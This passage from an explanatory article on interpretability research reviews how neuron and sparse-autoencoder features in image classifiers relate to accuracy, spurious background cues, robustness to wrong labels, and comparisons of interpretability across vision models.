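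Mu and Andreas also tested the edited photographs on three other networks trained on Places365: an AlexNet, a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-161. The recoloured water misled many of the networks, which suggests that they had learned the same bias from the training photographs. The igloo did not have this effect across networks, so that mistake was probably specific to the ResNet-18. An auditor who finds a mistake shared by many networks should look for more varied training photographs, since training another network on the same ones is unlikely to help.

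The two neurons also fail in different ways. The igloo neuron is polysemantic. The water neuron has a clear and sensible explanation, so any audit that checked only whether people can understand the classifier's neurons would count it in the classifier's favour.

These are a few chosen examples, and Mu and Andreas do not report how often such edits work. The original answer remained if the added object was too small, and adding a fire escape to a street changed the answer less reliably than adding an igloo to a corridor. An edit also changes the activations of many neurons at once, so it does not prove that the chosen neuron caused the new answer. Adding an unrelated object of the same size, or repeating the edit with the neuron set to zero, would test this. Mu and Andreas warn against treating explanations as causal proof.

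### Checking images without the usual companion

An object that usually appears alongside a class can inflate the classifier's accuracy on images where a neuron is active, so one should also measure this accuracy separately on images where that object is missing.

Suppose a neuron responds to cows' heads and is active on 1,000 photographs of cows. The classifier correctly classifies 95% of the 900 cows on grass but only 40% of the 100 cows elsewhere, with a margin of error of about 10 points for the latter. Its overall accuracy when the neuron is active is therefore 89.5%. The neuron detects cows' heads correctly, but the classifier gives the grass too much weight.

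This check does not work for a neuron that detects the companion itself, such as a grass neuron, because the neuron is inactive when the companion is absent. Testing it requires images that show the companion without the class, such as horses on grass. Neuhaus and colleagues collected such images from the web. For example, bird feeders are clearly visible in about 15% of ImageNet's training photographs of hummingbirds, and four ImageNet classifiers labeled photographs of feeders without hummingbirds as "hummingbird".

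One study defines a spurious feature as harmful if it can trigger the class by itself, and found 322 candidates in 233 ImageNet classes. Each was a weighted combination of neurons that people judged from example images.

Describable neurons can help find the right images even when the neurons are spurious. Wang and colleagues took the neurons that people had judged spurious for a class, measured how far each one's activation on an image was above or below its average for the class, and averaged these differences. Sorting otter photographs by this score puts otters in water at one end and otters on land at the other, without anyone having to label the backgrounds by hand.

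The study compared accuracy on the ten validation images that ranked highest for spurious features and the ten that ranked lowest, in each of 357 classes. All 89 classifiers were less accurate when the spurious features were absent, by about 10 to 30 percentage points. Different classifiers tended to have large gaps in the same classes, with an average correlation of 0.69. This supports the view that such biases come mainly from the training images.

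But in 15.7% of the classes, accuracy was lower when the companion was present. The most striking case was "car wheel", where accuracy was 54.2 points lower on images with the strongest spurious features. The companion there is a car, and a photograph that shows most of a car looks like it belongs to one of ImageNet's car classes. Some of these mistakes come from the labels. In the five classes where the companion did the most harm, 80% of the images with strong spurious features contained several objects, compared with 8% of those with weak ones. Before attributing the mistakes to the classifier, it therefore helps to look at the images with the strongest and weakest spurious features.

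When the companion is unknown, one can look for affected images directly. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* proposes applying the same small change to every training image and noting which predictions change. Rebalancing training with these images raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the true groups were known.

Correcting the classifier can make some of its right answers wrong, so anyone who does this should measure accuracy both with and without the companion, as *Inference Dynamics* (2026) does. When Wang and colleagues retrained the last layer on the 100 training images per class with the weakest spurious features, the gap shrank by 10 to 20 points, but overall validation accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points.

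## Comparing interpretable feature sets and whole models

Neurons are only one way to divide up a layer's output. Researchers can convert the same output into more interpretable features, or train a network to produce such features from the start, and then test whether a classifier that uses them makes fewer mistakes. They can also compare whole models by how well people understand their features. Both approaches measure the accuracy of whole classifiers, so neither directly shows how accurate a classifier is when a particular neuron is active.

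### Two ways to get monosemantic features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the output of one layer of another network. Its first half, the encoder, computes a long list of feature activations, keeps the $K$ largest and sets the rest to zero. Its second half, the decoder, rebuilds the layer's output from those $K$ features. If $f$ is the layer's output, then

$$z = \text{topK}(W_{enc}(f - b)), \qquad \hat{f} = W_{dec}\, z + b ,$$

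and training adjusts the weights and the constant $b$ to make $\hat{f}$ as close to $f$ as possible. With so few features available per image, each one has to account for something that recurs across images, which usually makes it easier to describe than a neuron.

The second way changes how the network learns. In ordinary contrastive learning, which needs no labels, the training program makes two altered copies of each photograph. It then adjusts the network so that copies of the same photograph give similar outputs and different photographs give dissimilar ones. It measures similarity by multiplying the two outputs neuron by neuron and adding the products.

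This does not determine which neuron responds to what. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and its output is (1, 0) for a dog and (0, 1) for an airplane, so the similarity is 0. Rotating both outputs by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), and the similarity is still 0. Training therefore does not favor the original outputs over the rotated ones, although after the rotation the second neuron responds equally to dogs and airplanes.

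*Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) replaced negative outputs with zero, which rules out the rotated version. Without negative values, products can no longer cancel out, so two dissimilar photographs must share few active features. About 90% of the features were zero for any given image, whereas almost none were zero with ordinary contrastive learning.

Removing negative values is not enough to make every neuron interpretable. The scene classifier that Mu and Andreas studied replaces negative totals with zero, yet they judged 31% of its neurons polysemantic. Zhou and Klindt (2026) offer a possible reason in *Complete or Sparse*. They prove that, under some assumptions about how the data arise, each neuron will represent exactly one underlying property of the data if activations are non-negative, training favours small activations, and there are exactly as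 many neurons as properties. A layer of 512 neurons probably has far more than 512 properties to represent, so it would not meet the last condition.

### Training on wrong labels

In *Beyond Interpretability*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether monosemantic features make a classifier more robust. They trained one ResNet-18 with ordinary contrastive learning and another with the non-negative method, then applied a sparse autoencoder to the ordinary one. The autoencoder had 2,048 features, 256 of them active per image. The researchers then froze the features and trained only a final layer to classify images from ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. To simulate bad data, they replaced a share of the training labels with random wrong ones but kept the test labels correct.

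| Share of training labels replaced | Ordinary features | Sparse autoencoder | Non-negative learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8% | 66.2% | 66.7% |
| 30% | 60.1% | 60.5% | 63.9% |
| 60% | 54.9% | 58.5% | 60.6% |
| 90% | 34.4% | 45.9% | 48.1% |

With correct labels, the three kinds of features did about equally well. The monosemantic features did better than the others as label noise increased, and at 90% noise the advantage was 11.5 points for the sparse autoencoder and 13.7 for non-negative learning. In the conference version of the paper, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) reported averages within 0.2 points of these, so the large differences are not due to chance.

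A classifier can reach 48% accuracy even when 90% of its training labels are wrong because the wrong labels are spread evenly over the other 99 classes. Among photographs of boathouses, for example, 10% still have the right label, while each wrong label appears on only about 0.9%. The right label is therefore about 11 times as common as any other. Real labelling mistakes are rarely so evenly spread, since people tend to confuse similar classes.

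The results on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, were similar. With 90% of the labels wrong, non-negative features reached 44.9%, compared with 35.7% for ordinary ones. With correct labels, however, the non-negative features were 1.7 points worse.

### Noisy images and few examples

The gains were much smaller when the labels were correct and the test images were unusual.

| Test images | Ordinary features | Sparse autoencoder | Non-negative learning |
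|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Gaussian noise | 28.9% | 30.7% | 33.3% |
| Strong uniform noise | 60.7% | 61.1% | 61.9% |
| Sketches | 23.5% | 24.4% | 25.2% |
| Images with altered textures | 16.5% | 17.2% | 18.7% |
| Images with blur and similar damage | 31.7% | 32.5% | 33.6% |

Monosemantic features did better in every row, but the advantage was at most about 2 points except for Gaussian noise. The small advantage matters because a classifier in use is more likely to be given unusual photographs than to have been trained on labels that are 90% wrong. These tests also provide little evidence about spurious features, because none of them removes something that usually appears with a class, such as the grass in photographs of cows.

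Zhang and colleagues also retrained the whole network on a small number of labelled photographs, with and without a step that sets negative features to zero. When they used 10% of the training images, the network with this step was 3.9 points more accurate on new images. It was less accurate on the training images, which suggests it had memorised less.

### Features behind right and wrong answers

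These results all compare one set of features with another. They do not show that, within a set, the classifier is right more often when the more monosemantic features are active. Another analysis by Zhang and colleagues comes closer to testing this.

Zhang and colleagues scored each feature by its semantic consistency, the share of the images activating it that belong to its most frequent class. They then found the most active feature for each image in the classifier trained with 90% wrong labels. These features had much higher scores for images the classifier got right than for those it got wrong. They also looked at the feature with the largest last-layer weight for each of two classes. The images that most activated this feature all had the same label for boathouses, the class with the highest accuracy, while they came from several classes for jeans, the class with the lowest.

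This result is in the same direction as Mu and Andreas's positive correlation, but it should be treated with caution for three reasons. The analysis covers only a classifier trained on mostly wrong labels. It also doesn't account for some classes being easier to recognise than others, as boathouses may be compared with jeans, whichever features a classifier uses. Finally, semantic consistency is based on the classes, so a feature with a high score is close to being a detector for one of the possible answers. Like class selectivity, it gives a low score to a feature that detects sky perfectly.

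The score also depends heavily on how often a feature is active. Ordinary contrastive features are almost never exactly zero, so every image counts as activating them. With 100 equally common classes, their score is 1% whatever they respond to, which matches the 1.0% that Zhang and colleagues report for ordinary features on ImageNet-100. They report 7.2% for the sparse autoencoder and 12.3% for non-negative learning. A feature that is active on 12.5% of the images, the average rate for this autoencoder, cannot score above 8%, because each class makes up only 1% of the images. The so-called monosemantic features are therefore more selective than the ordinary ones, but most still respond to many classes.

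### Whether sparsity alone explains the gains

Both methods make features sparse as well as monosemantic, and sparsity alone could protect a classifier from wrong labels. Training the final layer on a photograph changes only the weights of active features. If 256 of 2,048 features are active, a wrong label changes only an eighth of each class's weights. This would be true even if every feature were an arbitrary, uninterpretable mixture.

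Other work shows that sparsity can help even in models that weren't designed to be interpretable. *Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise* (2026) studies networks made of many sub-networks, only a few of which are active for any input. A sparse image model was about as accurate as an ordinary one on clean images, and its advantage grew with the noise, as in the first table above. In *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025), the weights are sparse, so each feature depends on only a few of the input numbers. Classifiers using these features resisted deliberate attacks better than those using the ordinary version, with competitive accuracy on clean images.

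Sparsity and monosemanticity are difficult to separate. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach et al., 2025) found that sparsity and the number of features had the strongest influence on how monosemantic an autoencoder's features are, so changing sparsity usually changes monosemanticity too. A useful control would replace the trained encoder's weights with random ones and still keep only the 256 largest activations. The resulting features would be equally sparse but not monosemantic. If they did as well as the trained encoder's features when labels are wrong, monosemanticity would not be the cause.

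Zhang and colleagues do offer a theoretical argument that does not depend on sparse activations. An image has two properties with strengths $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the label depends on which is stronger. A monosemantic feature equals $x_1$, and a polysemantic one equals $x_1 - x_2$. They measure how well a feature separates the two classes by

$$J = \frac{\Delta\mu}{\sigma_0 \sigma_1} ,$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the feature's averages for the two classes, and $\sigma_0$ and $\sigma_1$ are its standard deviations within them. With correct labels, the polysemantic feature is better (10.2 against 6.2), because it contains information about both properties. As the share of wrong labels rises, its $J$ falls faster, and from 25% onwards the monosemantic feature is ahead.

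However, this result depends on an unusual choice of measure. Doubling a feature's activations halves $J$, although the classifier could compensate by halving the feature's weight. Scaling the activations does not affect the measure $(\Delta\mu)^2/(\sigma_0\sigma_1)$. At 25% wrong labels, the same averages and standard deviations give a value of 0.78 for the polysemantic feature and 0.43 for the monosemantic one. The theory is therefore weak support for the claim. The simulation with 40 properties and 20 neurons is somewhat better evidence, since the monosemantic version did worse on clean data but better with noisy labels or inputs.

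Training for robustness may also make neurons less polysemantic. Neurons may be polysemantic because of *superposition*, the packing of extra features into a layer. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) reports that adversarial training caused small artificial networks to represent fewer features than standard training did, at least when features were moderately rare. Robustness and monosemanticity could therefore occur together even if monosemantic features did not improve robustness.

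### Tests against stronger alternatives

Later studies have compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods that might bring the same benefits. The largest, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), collected 113 tasks in which a simple classifier reads a fact from a language model's activations, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. The researchers expected interpretable features to help most under difficult conditions, so they tested scarce data, classes of unequal size, wrong labels and changed inputs.

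For scarce data and unequal classes, they found that adding classifiers based on sparse autoencoders to five standard methods gave no gain on average. With wrong labels, an autoencoder-based classifier did not perform meaningfully better than ordinary logistic regression. On eight tasks with changed inputs, such as text translated into another language, the autoencoder-based classifiers often did worse.

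This conflicts with the results on ImageNet-100, and the reason is unclear. Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks have two classes instead of 100, at most half of the labels are wrong, and the networks process text. The baselines may also matter, because their ordinary classifier had a tuned penalty on large weights, which also limits the damage from wrong labels. Repeating the ImageNet-100 experiment with a well-tuned penalty on the ordinary features would show how much of the 11-to-14-point advantage remains.

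CLIP, a model trained on captioned photographs, can classify images without further training. Fine-tuning it on ImageNet raises its accuracy there but lowers its accuracy on some sets of unusual images. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to limit this loss. Their method lets the model change the strength of features that are already active on an image and penalises it for activating new ones.

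| Method | Average accuracy on four sets of unusual images |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 59.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 59.1% |
| Limit on total change (L1) | 64.3% |
| Limit on squared change (L2) | 64.5% |
| Limit to the main directions of variation (PCA) | 64.5% |
| Limit based on a sparse autoencoder | 64.6% |

The autoencoder improved on ordinary fine-tuning by 5.5 points, but limits that don't use interpretable features improved on it by at least 5.2. Morelli and colleagues call the autoencoder's gain over such limits marginal. The exception was a collection of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, on which CLIP does poorly without fine-tuning. On photographs from new locations, the autoencoder scored 38.1 and the squared limit 34.7, although the autoencoder's results varied by 1.6 points between runs.

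Monosemantic features can thus accompany large gains in robustness, but there is little evidence that monosemanticity causes them. No study appears to have repeated the wrong-label experiment with features that are equally sparse but polysemantic.

### Comparing whole models

If interpretable features made classifiers more accurate, models with more interpretable features might be more accurate overall. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in six vision transformers, which are networks that process an image as a grid of patches. Two, ViT-S and ViT-B, learned from labelled photographs. The other four are foundation models, which learn from large collections without class labels and can be adapted to many tasks.

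Colin and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to extract features from each model's final output. For each of 559 photographs, they took the three features that mattered most to the model's prediction. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a feature, heatmaps of where it responded, and an artificial image made to activate it. One group clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new photograph. Each click was scored by the feature's activation at that point, with 50 meaning average for the photograph. Another group described the feature in words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. A program measured how well each description matched the images and how similar people's descriptions were to one another. The analysis used about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

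| Model | Location score | Match of description to images | Agreement between people | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models were more accurate on ImageNet than ViT-B, which is about the same size, but scored lower on the three measures of understanding. Across the six models, the rank correlation with ImageNet accuracy was −0.48 for the location score and −0.60 for the match between descriptions and images. Neither correlation is statistically significant, and Colin and colleagues conclude that interpretability is largely unrelated to performance.

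Six models are too few for that conclusion, even though thousands of responses make each model's score more precise. A correlation across six points has to reach about ±0.81 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Even if the true correlation were −0.60, a study of this size would detect it only about one time in five. The approximate 95% interval around −0.60 runs from −0.95 to 0.41, so the data are compatible with a strong trade-off, no relationship or a modest positive one. The correlations with accuracy at outlining objects in ADE20K were also negative, and one reached −0.77 but was still not significant.

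Colin and colleagues found that models whose features respond to small, confined areas of an image had more understandable features, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.99. DINOv3, whose training encourages such features, scored well above DINOv2 at locating features and is one of the most capable models in the group. DINOv3 is only one example, but it makes an unavoidable trade-off between interpretability and capability less likely.

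The paper also warns that interpretable features are not evidence that a model is reliable, because a model with them may still fail on unusual images.

### A flaw in the older test

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* had already compared nine models using the forced-choice test, in which people pick which of two new images activates a neuron more. The models' ImageNet accuracy ranged from about 60% to 85%, but their interpretability scores were all around 80% and showed no relationship with accuracy. When people saw artificial images instead of photographs as examples, more accurate models tended to score somewhat lower.

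Colin and colleagues found that participants can choose by elimination in this test, without knowing what the neuron responds to, because the examples include weakly activating images. If the weak examples all show corn and one of the new images shows corn, the other image is probably the answer.

To measure the effect, the researchers replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the neuron's range, which carry almost no information about what it detects. People should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the transformer ViT-B/32.

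In the original study, the ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. Subtracting the new baselines leaves 23 points for the ResNet-50 and about 26 for ViT-B/32, which reverses their order. But if each gain is instead divided by the largest possible gain, both models score about 57% (23/40 for the ResNet-50 and 26.4/46.4 for ViT-B/32). The original 3-point difference therefore doesn't show that either model is more interpretable. The other seven models have no measured baseline, so small differences between them are equally uncertain.

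The flaw may also affect scores for single neurons. A neuron whose weak examples all look alike could get a high score even if nobody understands what activates it. The Machine Interpretability Score, the automatic version of the test, also uses the weak examples and reproduces people's answers, so it probably has the same flaw. Anyone who correlates these scores with accuracy when active should first measure a baseline for each neuron.

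### Feeling sure about a feature

The new study also shows that people's confidence is a poor guide to whether they have understood a feature. DINOv2 had the highest average confidence of the six models, but the lowest scores for location and agreement and the second lowest for descriptions. Average confidence ranged only from 3.38 to 3.68, so the ranking may not mean much. Confidence is still of little use for telling the two kinds of model apart, because it hardly varied while understanding did.

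This is a problem for audits that rely on a person looking at a neuron's top images and deciding that its meaning is obvious. An easy way to check that judgment is to ask the auditor to predict where the neuron will respond in new photographs.

### Correlations within and between models

Mu and Andreas found a correlation of 0.31 across neurons in one model, while Colin and colleagues compared models with each other. Both results can be correct even if they have opposite signs. The following invented example has three models with three neurons each.

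| Model | IoU of its three neurons | Accuracy when each is active | Average IoU | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 | 78%, 80%, 82% | 0.06 | 80% |
| B | 0.08, 0.10, 0.12 | 68%, 70%, 72% | 0.10 | 70% |
| C | 0.12, 0.14, 0.16 | 58%, 60%, 62% | 0.14 | 60% |

Within each model, accuracy rises by 1 percentage point for every 0.01 increase in IoU, and the correlation is 1. Across the three models' averages, accuracy falls by 2.5 points for every 0.01 increase in IoU, and the correlation is −1. Pooling all nine neurons gives a correlation of −0.79, which would hide the positive relationship within each model. If the models' average accuracies were 70%, 80% and 70%, the correlation between models would be zero, but the correlation within each model would still be 1.

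This can happen because models differ in many ways that neurons in the same model do not. A model trained on more photographs may be more accurate and also have features that are harder to name. Such differences affect comparisons between models but cannot produce a correlation among neurons within one model. The experiments that penalised class selectivity avoided much of this problem by changing one part of training and keeping the architecture and images the same.

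The correlation across models is the relevant one for choosing a model, but deciding how far to trust a model's answer when a certain neuron is active requires the correlation within that model.

With enough models, a single regression can estimate both. If $x_{mn}$ is the interpretability of neuron $n$ in model $m$, $\bar{x}_m$ is the model's average and $A_{mn}$ is the accuracy when the neuron is active, one fits

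$$A_{mn} = \alpha + \beta_{between}\, \bar{x}_m + \beta_{within}\, (x_{mn} - \bar{x}_m) .$$

Colin and colleagues' data would be a good place to start. They scored between 545 and 1,305 features in each of six models and trained an ImageNet classifier on each model's output, so what remains is to compute that classifier's accuracy on the images that activate each feature. Six models are too few to estimate $\beta_{between}$ well, but hundreds of features per model could be enough to estimate $\beta_{within}$ fairly precisely and check whether its sign is the same in all six.
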